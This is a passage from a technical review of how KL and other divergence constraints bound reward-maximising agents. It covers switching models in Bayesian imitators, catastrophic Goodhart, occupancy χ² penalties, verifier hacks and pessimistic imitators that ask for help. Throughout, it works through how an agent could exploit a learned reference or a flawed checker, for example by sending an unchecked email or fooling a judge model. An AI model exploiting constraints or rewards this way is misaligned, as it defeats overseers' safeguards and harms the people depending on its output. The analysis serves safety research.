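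The proposition gives no date for the event, though, and ten to the power of ten billion steps is too long to wait. A more practical version follows from the way programs encode whole numbers. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a code that takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits for a number n, plus a constant. An agent that wants to switch at once can use the current step number as its event. An agent that can wait a little longer can use the next power of two, which only requires the exponent. Leaving out constants, this part of the cost is:

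| Steps so far | Cost of switching now | Cost at the next power of two |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 19.8 nats | 6.0 nats (at step 1,048,576) |
| One billion | 27.5 nats | 6.6 nats (at about 1.07 billion) |
| One trillion | 35.0 nats | 7.0 nats (at about 1.10 trillion) |

The time elapsed never has to more than double to reach the next power of two. With a million times as much experience, waiting for it takes only about one more nat. Other events may come sooner and be just as easy to describe, such as a new calendar year or the first message in a new language.

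Ebtekar and Cohen also show that moments like these must be rare. They measure how novel a moment is by its stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at that moment. The related stopping probability is the chance that a random program halts there. A program can halt only once on a given history, so the stopping probabilities along it add up to less than one. Therefore, in a history of any length, fewer than about a million moments can have a stopping probability above one in a million.

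In a history of a trillion tokens, then, at most about one moment in a million is this easy to single out. An agent forced to switch at a random moment would usually need more bits to specify it, but an agent that waits can choose an easier one. For any fixed number of bits, such moments eventually run out, because there are only finitely many programs of that length. No general procedure can calculate when this happens.

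### How much more data helps

Watching the human for longer eliminates some switching models. If the worker keeps asking for checks after the first out-of-office reply, every model that predicted a switch at that point loses its weight. But this evidence can't eliminate models that predict a switch at an event that hasn't happened yet, because their predictions so far have matched the true model's.

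More data might still help through the term K(v · ξ(h)). The probability of the history shrinks as the history gets longer, and specifying such a small number exactly could take at least as many bits as the history itself. A long history would then make the bound on divergence too large to matter.

The paper's proof leaves this term as it is, but rounding makes it much smaller. The theorem allows any target below V*, so we can accept a 1% loss of utility and choose any number between 99% and 100% of W = V* · ξ(h). Let e be the whole number for which W lies between 2^(−e) and twice that. The interval of acceptable numbers is at least 2^(−e)/100 wide. Multiples of 2^(−e)/128 are closer together than this, so at least one falls inside the interval, and it has the form j · 2^(−(e+7)) with j below 256.

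A program can specify j with 8 bits and e with about log₂ e + 2 log₂ log₂ e bits. Unless V* is tiny, e is close to −log₂ ξ(h), the length in bits of the best code for the history under the mixture. The term therefore needs to grow only about logarithmically with that length. It is about 48 bits (33 nats) for a history of a billion bits and about 59 bits (41 nats) for a trillion, plus a constant in each case.

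The bound therefore depends slightly on the amount of data. A thousand times more data raises this term by about 7.5 nats, and the developers would need about 10⁴² times as much data to raise it by 100 nats. In practice, they cannot collect enough data to restore the constraint.

Even logarithmic growth may overstate how much the switching model's description must lengthen. The model could contain a fixed limit on computing time instead of a utility mark. Any limit above some threshold would work, so the program could use a huge round number with a short description. The limit need not add more than K(v · ξ(h)) plus a constant to the description length, because the original mark already determines how long the search runs, and it may add much less.

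### Whether high reward means harm

Theorem 1 is about reward, so it implies harm only if the policies that earn nearly the most reward are harmful. Ebtekar and Cohen summarise earlier arguments that a capable reward maximiser may take control of the channel that delivers its reward, exploit unforeseen mistakes in the reward, or seek power over future outcomes.

Some rewards don't have this property. If an agent's only reward is for beating a weak opponent at chess on an isolated computer, ordinary good play earns nearly the maximum, and Theorem 1 would give no cause for concern. But designers who were confident their reward was this harmless would have little need for a KL constraint. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far a flawed reward can move the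 policy but does not repair the reward.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader questioned whether novelty is a special problem for imitation. The reader argued that if a designer can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, the designer should usually be able to extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another reader replied that rewards can be extrapolated further than behaviour, because a person could confidently reward a system for curing malaria even if the intermediate steps were things no person would do.

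In the theorem, the agent is given its exact utility function, while the imitator must infer the human's behaviour from a record. An agent that also had to learn its reward from experience would be uncertain about how a new event might affect that reward. Ebtekar and Cohen use this uncertainty for safety. Their agent hands control to a trusted mentor in novel situations because these might bring a very low reward.

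### How short the descriptions are

Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, so the description in the worked example is far shorter than any real one would be. The length depends heavily on U. If the agent's observations include its reward, "add up the rewards" is a very short utility function. If the agent never observes its reward, and the reward comes from a separate neural network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, writing out the network takes 112 billion bits. A shorter description might exist, but nobody knows how much shorter, and the bound could be far too large to be informative.

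The choice of programming language matters too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the standard result that changing the universal machine (in effect, the language) changes description lengths only by a constant. That constant matters little for a claim about unlimited sequences of data, but for an agent with a budget of 20 nats, a constant of a few hundred bits would determine whether the theorem applies.

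Suppose, more realistically, that the event, the utility function and the connecting code take 1,000 bytes, so Δ is 8,000 bits, or about 5,545 nats. An agent with a total budget of 20 nats cannot follow the switching policy with certainty, but it can follow it with a small probability and copy the imitator the rest of the time. Because KL divergence is convex, following the policy with probability x produces a divergence of at most x times the full amount. A budget of 20 nats therefore allows a probability of at least 0.36%, or about one episode in 277. A large Δ can thus make the failure rarer without preventing it, though this calculation goes beyond the theorem.

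Constraints that scale with episode length are weaker. If designers allow an average of 0.08 nats per token, about the rate in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the agent can accumulate an unused allowance of 5,545 nats in roughly 70,000 tokens. Under a fixed penalty of β = 0.1 per nat, the penalty for the switch is about 555 units of reward. An agent that gains an extra half unit at each step recovers this in about 1,100 steps. The theorem is most worrying for agents that act for a long time, and much less so for a model that writes one short answer.

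### Whether the agent can afford to wait

Cohen and colleagues say the agent can wait when its utility function doesn't require urgent action. An agent that must finish its task within a few hundred tokens may see no simple new event in time, or may see one when too little reward is left to justify switching. A short episode therefore offers some protection that the theorem doesn't account for.

But an agent may not need to wait for an unprecedented event, because a deployed system often starts in circumstances that its training data never covered, if only because the date is later. An event is unprecedented in this sense if it is absent from what the imitator has learned from, even if it is routine in the world. The imitator must also be able to detect the event. A language model that sees only the current conversation cannot condition its predictions on a step count, a calendar date or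 a server failure unless some sign of it appears in the text.

### From Solomonoff induction to real predictors

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative result is that it relies on Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. They define a series of computable approximations and argue that as the approximation improves and the agent gets more computing time, the constraint becomes quite weak in unprecedented situations. They defend the idealisation on the grounds that it represents "unbelievably careful and open-minded probabilistic reasoning", so its failure should make us wary of machine learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded.

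The proof relies on only two properties of Solomonoff induction. The predictor includes a switching version of each candidate model, and its prior gives that version a reasonable share of the original's weight. Any Bayesian predictor with these two properties has the same weakness. An imitator with only two fixed candidate models lacks these properties, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But that imitator would also predict badly when a new event, such as a new manager or a fire alarm, changes the worker's behaviour.

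It is less clear whether neural networks have these properties. Ebtekar and Cohen cite recent work by Buzaglo, Lotfi, Mingard and others as evidence that large networks favour simple functions, and that this may explain their success as approximations to Solomonoff induction. Besides a general preference for simplicity, the proof requires the network to assign a noticeable probability to a switch from human behaviour to reward maximisation.

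A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it cannot run the open-ended search that the proof's optimiser performs. It could more easily represent a switch to a fixed routine, such as repeating a phrase. In an experiment with Mixtral, Cohen and colleagues found that an agent could push its reference model into a routine of saying nothing, but they acknowledge that optimality was not what made this routine simple. Their experiment therefore does not test the premise that near-optimal policies have short descriptions.

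## The view that the reward or the distance measure is to blame

If the reference policy were an exact copy of the office worker, the argument of Cohen and colleagues would no longer apply, because an exact copy gives no probability to anything the worker would never do. But a KL constraint could still fail. The reward might contain errors so large that an agent can exploit them with a very small change in behaviour. Or the penalty might compare actions when the harm lies in the situations those actions lead to. Researchers who hold this view want to change the reward or the distance measure, and some have proved that the choice matters.

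### Huge reward for a tiny change

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward U into the true utility V and an error X, so that U = V + X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How much the error matters depends on the tail of the reward distribution, which is the probability F(t) that an output of the reference policy scores above t. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(at) · F(t) grows without limit for every positive a. A normal distribution has a light tail, while financial returns have a heavy one.

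With a heavy tail, an agent can raise its average reward as far as it likes at almost no cost in KL divergence. It picks a high threshold t and makes the outputs that score above t more likely, until their total probability is c/t. It keeps the relative probabilities within that group, and within everything else, as they were. Since each output in the group scores more than t, the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The divergence from the reference is about

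(c/t) · ln( c / (t · F(t)) ).

Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold shrinks the penalty towards zero without shrinking the gain.

If F(t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and the threshold is 10,000, the agent raises the probability of the extreme outputs from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This increases its average reward by about 15 points and requires a divergence of 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, F(t) = exp(−t), the same method would gain 10 points and require about 10 nats, however high the threshold.

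The result also holds for language models because a model builds a text by appending tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. The agent can apply the recipe to whole texts and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce them. By the chain rule, the expected divergences at each token add up to the same small divergence as for whole texts.

In the first example, the agent behaves just as the reference would in 999 episodes out of 1,000. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true utility has a light tail under the reference, such a small divergence cannot raise average utility by much. The agent then earns an enormous reward but is about as useful as before.

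"Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieves nothing, a milder failure than the one Cohen and colleagues fear. The average utility stays near the reference's unless the harmful side of V also has a heavy tail. That exception matters for safety because if one email in a thousand could bankrupt the firm, 0.02 nats would be enough to bankrupt it.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together, so real improvement is possible. They worry more about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. The agent can then raise its reward with little added divergence by making its rare hacks more extreme, and it may sacrifice ordinary quality to stay on target.

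The same problem can arise without KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among outputs above a reward threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's average utility falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises. A quantilizer's cap on harm would still hold, but making it very selective would not improve its average utility over the reference's.

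### What light tails protect, and what reward models look like

Light tails help a great deal if the error X is also independent of the true utility V. The optimal penalised policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the first factor raises V regardless of X. If both are standard normal, a 10-nat budget raises each by about 3.2 standard deviations, so half of the gain in reward is a gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average also grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

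Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. In their counterexample, an output's quality, V, is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with V between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward looks unbiased. But nearly all the outputs with very high scores have V between −1 and 1, because only those outputs can have a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of the selected outputs approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the better outputs in that range need a smaller error to reach a high score. In either case, further selection stops helping.

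They tested two open reward models to see which case applies to real ones, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

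Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. An agent could gain far more reward within 13 nats by ordinary selection. Catastrophic Goodhart looks unlikely for these two models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the overoptimisation other researchers have measured comes from dependence between error and quality.

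Developers can also rule out the heavy-tailed case by bounding the reward. This is harmless if the true reward is bounded. But a stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profits would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limits, so the clipping would create a new error in the reward.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) question whether the penalty should compare action probabilities. Their main example is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, whose insulin the agent controls. The true reward measures health, but the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stays close to it in action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

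A simple case shows how the drift builds up. Suppose the reference policy turns a dial one notch up or down with equal probability, and the agent turns it up 55% of the time. The divergence is 0.005 nats per step. After 10,000 steps, the agent's dial is about 1,000 notches up, while the reference policy's is rarely more than 200 notches from its starting point.

A budget on total divergence limits this kind of drift, because the divergence between the situations two policies reach cannot exceed the divergence between their whole histories. The agent with the dial has used 50 nats by step 10,000, so a budget of 20 nats would stop it after about 4,000 steps. By then the dial would be about 400 notches up, already six standard deviations from what the reference would do. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to penalties that average over steps. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost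 no such penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true reward.

They propose to compare occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. In place of KL divergence they use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ²(μ_π || μ_ref) = Σ μ_π(s,a)² / μ_ref(s,a) − 1.

The χ² divergence is the average of the ratio μ_π/μ_ref over the state-action pairs the agent visits, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalizes the agent far less for visiting state-action pairs that the reference policy almost never visits.

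### The χ² guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In their traffic simulator, for example, a designer might reward average speed, because in ordinary driving higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But optimising average speed produces cars that block the on-ramps to keep the motorway clear, and the correlation seen in ordinary driving no longer holds.

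Measure the true gain G over the reference in standard deviations of the true reward, and the proxy gain P in standard deviations of the proxy, both taken under the reference. Their theorem is

G ≥ (1/r) · ( P − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

The derivation starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the reference. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to the agent can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

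With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² divergence of 9, the true gain is at least 0.77 standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the bound is −1.2, so the agent may be worse than the reference. A positive bound guarantees real improvement, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent can achieve one. Designers need r to compute the bound, and r depends on the true reward, which they cannot measure directly.

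The Cauchy–Schwarz step also shows why χ² handles heavy tails better than KL. An agent can raise its proxy reward by at most √χ² standard deviations, so the recipe of Kwa and colleagues fails under a χ² limit whenever the reward has finite variance under the reference. In the example with F(t) = 1/t³, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a χ² divergence of about a million. If the tail is as heavy as 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite and the recipe also works under a χ² limit. A cap on the ratio itself, like a quantilizer's, still limits the gain in that case, because it requires only that the reward have a finite average. Kwa and colleagues point out that moving the KL penalty from actions to states doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem.

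According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2024) also argue for χ² divergence as a better-founded alternative to KL in training on human preferences. Huang and colleagues' method resembles direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Their work is mainly theoretical.

### Results by environment

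An occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference's, and used its output to estimate the ratio. They compared penalties in five environments: traffic control, glucose control, a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward omits the political cost of lockdowns, a language model trained on a small reward model with a larger one serving as the true reward, and a grid world where a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered.

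The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, so −1.15 beats −1.33.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
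| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen in training without one. In glucose control, only the occupancy penalties improved on the reference. The advantage of χ² over KL was less consistent. The best result in the pandemic simulator, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone. In traffic, a χ² penalty on states alone did barely better than the reference. For the language model, the difference between χ² and KL was smaller than the spread between KL runs.

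These figures also use the best penalty strength in each case. Designers without the true reward couldn't pick that strength as reliably, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

The distinction between actions and states disappears for a chatbot that writes one answer, because the prompt is the only state and the chatbot doesn't choose it. The distinction returns when the chatbot holds a long conversation or uses tools.

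### Why total variation does worse

Total variation distance is an alternative to KL, but it is not stricter. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising reward within a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the human.

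The proof is by exchange. Suppose the agent gave more probability than the reference does to some course of action that begins with a suboptimal step. Moving a small part of that excess to a course that is optimal throughout would earn more reward. The new policy would still be within the limit, because removing the probability brings the agent closer to the reference by the amount moved, and adding it elsewhere takes the agent away by at most the same amount. The first policy therefore wasn't the best available.

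With a limit of 1%, the agent therefore moves 1% of its probability from the worst-scoring behaviour to the best-scoring. If sending unchecked emails scores best, it does so 1% of the time, although the worker never would. A KL limit would rule this out because the KL divergence would be infinite, which is why Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL.

The total variation limit guarantees that no harm becomes more than one percentage point more likely, while a 10-nat KL budget can allow a much larger increase. But the total variation limit gives no extra protection against harms that are rarer, or even impossible, under the reference.

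### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes penalising the squared size of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters, instead of measuring distance from a reference. This steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the model barely affect its reward.

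The argument for this assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, so similar responses deserve similar scores. If the proxy gives two similar responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Sharp peaks in the proxy are therefore suspicious, and a model at a flat maximum produces fewer similar responses with very different scores.

In one experiment, a small language model trained on maths problems, with another language model judging its answers. The gradient grew sharply when the model began to fool the judge, and the model's true score collapsed. This didn't happen with gradient regularisation, which also did better than a KL penalty across several tasks.

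The paper also offers an explanation for why reference resets help. This existing technique periodically replaces the reference in the KL penalty with a recent version of the trained model. The paper finds that resets lead to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate, and that they improve results on a summarisation task.

The theory assumes continuous actions and a measure of distance between them, but such a measure is hard to define for text. The theory also doesn't rule out regions where the reward is flat and wrong. For example, if every unchecked email gets the maximum reward whatever its wording, the reward has no sharp peak to avoid.

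### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Many language models now train on tasks where a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This reward is bounded, so catastrophic Goodhart in its pure form cannot occur, but the checker may accept wrong answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call an accepted wrong answer a hack and ask what training can reveal about hacks without further information about correctness.

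They conclude that, in general, one cannot tell from the training record whether the accepted answers are correct or hacks. The checker gives the same rewards whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are hacks, so the model makes the same updates and leaves the same record. If the labels are swapped, so that correct answers count as hacks and hacks as correct, a method that reduced hacks now reduces correct answers. Therefore, no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This includes gradient regularisation and a KL penalty whose reference is the same under both labellings.

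A KL penalty limits how far the probability of hacking can move from the reference's. Moya and colleagues show that, in idealised training that starts at the reference, the divergence never exceeds (1 − a)/β, where a is the initial acceptance rate. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K nats changes the probability of a hack by at most √(K/2), so if the reference rarely hacks and K is small, the agent will rarely hack either. But the bound can be loose. With a = 0.6 and β = 0.1, K could reach 4 nats, and the inequality then doesn't limit the change. For the bound to guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points, β would have to be at least 20.

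At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the reference's weight on every accepted answer is multiplied by the same factor, exp(1/β), so hacks and correct answers keep the ratio they had under the reference. A reference that rarely hacks is therefore a poor safeguard if it succeeds even more rarely. If it hacks a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and solves it once in 10,000, then at β = 0.1 the optimal agent passes the check in 96% of its attempts, including the 87% in which it hacks.

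Actual training may not preserve even that ratio. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, using a checker that checked only the last two digits. The model started from a mixture of correct answers, hacks and failures. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers, but the share that were correct had fallen to 2.2%. The researchers then audited accepted answers for correctness and used the results to push training away from hacks. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

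### Whether a better distance protects a predictor

None of these results required a flawed copy of the human. When the reference is a learned predictor, the choice of distance still affects how much an agent can exploit the predictor. Suppose the predictor gives a harmful policy a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, as in the 20-bit switching model. The agent follows this policy with probability x and otherwise acts as the rest of the predictor would.

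If an event has a reference probability of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰), a 10-nat limit on KL divergence allows its probability under the agent's policy, x, to reach about 76%. A quantilizer that caps the likelihood ratio at e¹⁰ allows 2.1%. The χ² divergence is about x²/2⁻²⁰, so a limit of 100 allows 1%.

The comparison is unfair because these three limits aren't equally strict. A ratio cap of C guarantees a χ² divergence of at most C − 1, which in turn guarantees a KL divergence of at most ln C. A KL limit of 10 nats therefore corresponds to a χ² limit of about 22,025. The table includes this χ² limit, along with a policy whose description is 40 bits long and a policy that the reference rules out.

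| Limit | Weight 2⁻²⁰ | Weight 2⁻⁴⁰ | Weight zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 10 nats | 76% | 38% | 0 |
| χ², 22,025 | 14% | 0.014% | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio, e¹⁰ | 2.1% | 0.000002% | 0 |
| χ², 100 | 1.0% | 0.001% | 0 |
| Total variation, 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

At equal strictness, KL is still by far the weakest of the three. How quickly each allowance shrinks across the columns, as descriptions get longer, matters more. Each extra bit of description halves what a ratio cap allows and divides what a χ² limit allows by about 1.4, while 20 extra bits only halve what a KL budget allows. If real switching models take thousands of bits, a ratio cap or a χ² limit would make them negligible over a whole episode. This is the strongest reason to think a better distance measure would help.

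Reference resets have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 nat, but the reference resets to the agent's own policy each time it uses up the budget. If the harmful policy's initial probability is 2⁻²⁰, the agent can follow it with a probability of 9.5% after the first round, 68% after the second and 100% after the third. With a single budget of 3 nats and no resets, the probability could reach 26%.

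The occupancy version of χ² also has a gap that the table doesn't show. It measures shares of time, so a single harmful action counts for little in a long episode. For example, the reference might take some action in one episode in a million, while the agent takes it once in every episode of 10,000 steps. If nothing else differs, the χ² divergence between their occupancy measures is only about 100, whereas the divergence between their distributions over whole episodes is about a million. An action with lasting effects would increase the occupancy divergence more, because it would change all the later states too. The network that estimates the ratio also learns from samples of the reference's behaviour, which will seldom include a one-in-a-million action.

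All these limits are relative to the predictor's probabilities, including the mistaken ones, so they restrict the harmful policy no more than they would if the worker really did follow it once in a million episodes. To keep the harmful policy to fewer than one episode in 10,000, designers would need a ratio cap of about 105, and the same cap would apply to every useful plan to which the predictor assigns a low probability.

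## The view that the agent should be tied to a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy, because a stricter distance measure cannot correct one that gives harmful behaviour too much probability. They would replace the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". In the Bayesian imitator, a candidate model with a weight of one in a million can add one in a million to the probability of a harmful action. Their pessimistic imitator instead uses the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives the action, and asks the human for help when the candidates disagree.

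Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed this pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) to act on its own, without pursuing a reward. Cohen and colleagues use it as the reference policy for a reward-seeking agent.

### The plausible set, the minimum and the request for help

The imitator ranks its candidate models by posterior weight. A model belongs to the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small threshold that the designers choose. Suppose four models have weights of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and α is 0.01. The second model is in the set because it has about 9% of the combined weight of the top two. The third has only 0.9% of the combined weight of the top three, so it is excluded, and so is the fourth. The set never holds more than 1/α models, because the model ranked nth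 has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n.

The imitator then gives each action a the lowest probability it has under any plausible model ν:

ν_α(a) = min ν(a), over all ν in the plausible set.

If the plausible models agree, these probabilities add up to one. If they disagree, there is a shortfall,

θ = 1 − Σ ν_α(a),

and this is the probability with which the imitator asks the human to choose the action. It updates its weights only on the human's choices, because its own actions are no evidence about the human.

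### How a switching model leads to a request

In the office worker example, the manager's first out-of-office reply has just arrived. Suppose the imitator has two candidates, an ordinary model of the worker and a switching model with about a millionth of the ordinary model's weight. They have made identical predictions until now, so the imitator has never needed to query the worker. With α = 10⁻⁸, both are in the plausible set.

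| Next step | Ordinary model | Switching model | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the manager | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Ask the manager's deputy | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Send unchecked | 0 | 100% | one in a million | 0 |
| Request help from the worker | – | – | – | 100% |

An agent tied to the Bayesian imitator can send the email for a penalty of about 13.8 nats. With the pessimistic imitator, every action, including sending the email, has an infinite penalty, so the agent has to ask the worker, who waits for the manager. The switching model assigned zero probability to waiting, so it loses all its weight, and from then on the imitator can handle out-of-office replies without asking.

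The ordinary model is the true one here, and the imitator would have been just as safe if a larger α had excluded the switching model. A wrong model in the plausible set can lower an action's probability but never raise it. Safety therefore depends only on keeping the true model in the set, and the designers don't need to identify or remove dangerous models.

### Keeping the true model in the set

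Let w be the prior weight of the true model of the human. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if α is below δ · w, the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof tracks one divided by the true model's posterior weight. When the human chooses an action a, Bayes' rule multiplies this quantity by ξ(a)/μ(a), where ξ is the Bayesian average and μ is the true model. Averaged over the human's choices, the multiplier is Σ μ(a) · ξ(a)/μ(a), which is at most one, so the quantity never rises on average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for that growth. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below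 δ · w, where w is its starting weight. Since the weights sum to one, an α smaller than δ · w then keeps the true model in the set.

While the true model is in the set, ν_α(a) cannot exceed μ(a) for any action. For any agent policy π it follows that

KL(π || ν_α) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a)/ν_α(a) ) ≥ Σ π(a) · ln( π(a)/μ(a) ) = KL(π || μ).

An agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within b nats of the human. The same holds for a whole episode, because the inequality between ν_α and μ holds at every step. The argument works for other measures too. If an agent's probability of taking any action is at most C times that of ν_α, it is also at most C times that of the human. This restores the quantilizer's guarantee when the reference is learned.

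Tying the agent to a pessimistic imitator prevents the exploit that works against a Bayesian imitator, but it doesn't make a KL budget any stricter than it would be with a perfect copy of the human. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can still raise the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to one half. The constraint fully rules out only things the human would never do.

### How often it asks

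An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the requests. If θ is the probability of a request at each step and |A| is the number of available actions, then

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over an unlimited future. The cube appears because the imitator learns only when it asks. Over the occasions when it sees the human's choice, the squares of the shortfalls have a finite sum. Each such occasion has a probability of θ, which adds the third factor.

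The sum of cubes can be finite even if the requests never stop, as long as they become rarer. If θ were one over the square root of the step number, for example, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps, and about once every 1,000 steps by the end.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also show that events that are unlikely when the human acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. At each step, the imitator picks an action itself with at most the human's probability, and hands the choice to the human with probability θ, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the human's. These factors multiply over time, and the resulting bound shrinks very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the human. The result also requires a condition they call fairness: neither the environment nor the human reacts to who chose the earlier actions. A worker who starts answering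 carelessly after many interruptions would violate this condition.

### The travel agency experiment

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran the imitator on a small invented problem. An employee of a luxury travel agency chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request she specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Her probability of saying yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each combination of client and feature, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits if the recommendations make some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the client's own, so a client who always wants a Michelin star will leave after one restaurant without one.

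With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps across 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client ever quit. Clients make requests in three-eighths of the steps on average, so the imitator handled about 96% of the recommendations without help.

At step 1,000 of one run, the model with nearly all the weight gave a certain combination of features a probability of 0.22. The imitator was cautious enough to use 0.11 instead, because another plausible model gave that probability, even though it had only about a four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

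The theorems guarantee far less than the experiment showed. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the actual sum could not have exceeded 32,768. The bound on unlikely events is informative about this run only if the event's probability under the employee is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). So the experiment is better evidence than the theorems that the imitator can be practical, but it tested an easy case. The employee's habits never change, and none of the half-million models describes a person who behaves normally until some event and then behaves differently.

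### Choosing α when people can change

The choice of α depends on w, the prior weight of the true model, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they have no general guidance for estimating w. This is a serious difficulty with the very large model classes that make switching models possible.

Suppose the shortest program that describes the worker takes K bits, so w is about 2 to the minus K. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, α must be about 7 bits smaller than w. Even after the record favours the true model, the plausible set will then include switching models up to about K + 7 bits longer than the true model. Specifying one step among a million takes only about 20 bits. If K is in the thousands, then at every step some plausible model will predict a sudden change, and the imitator will ask for help every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound on the number of requests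 grows 16-fold with each extra bit in K.

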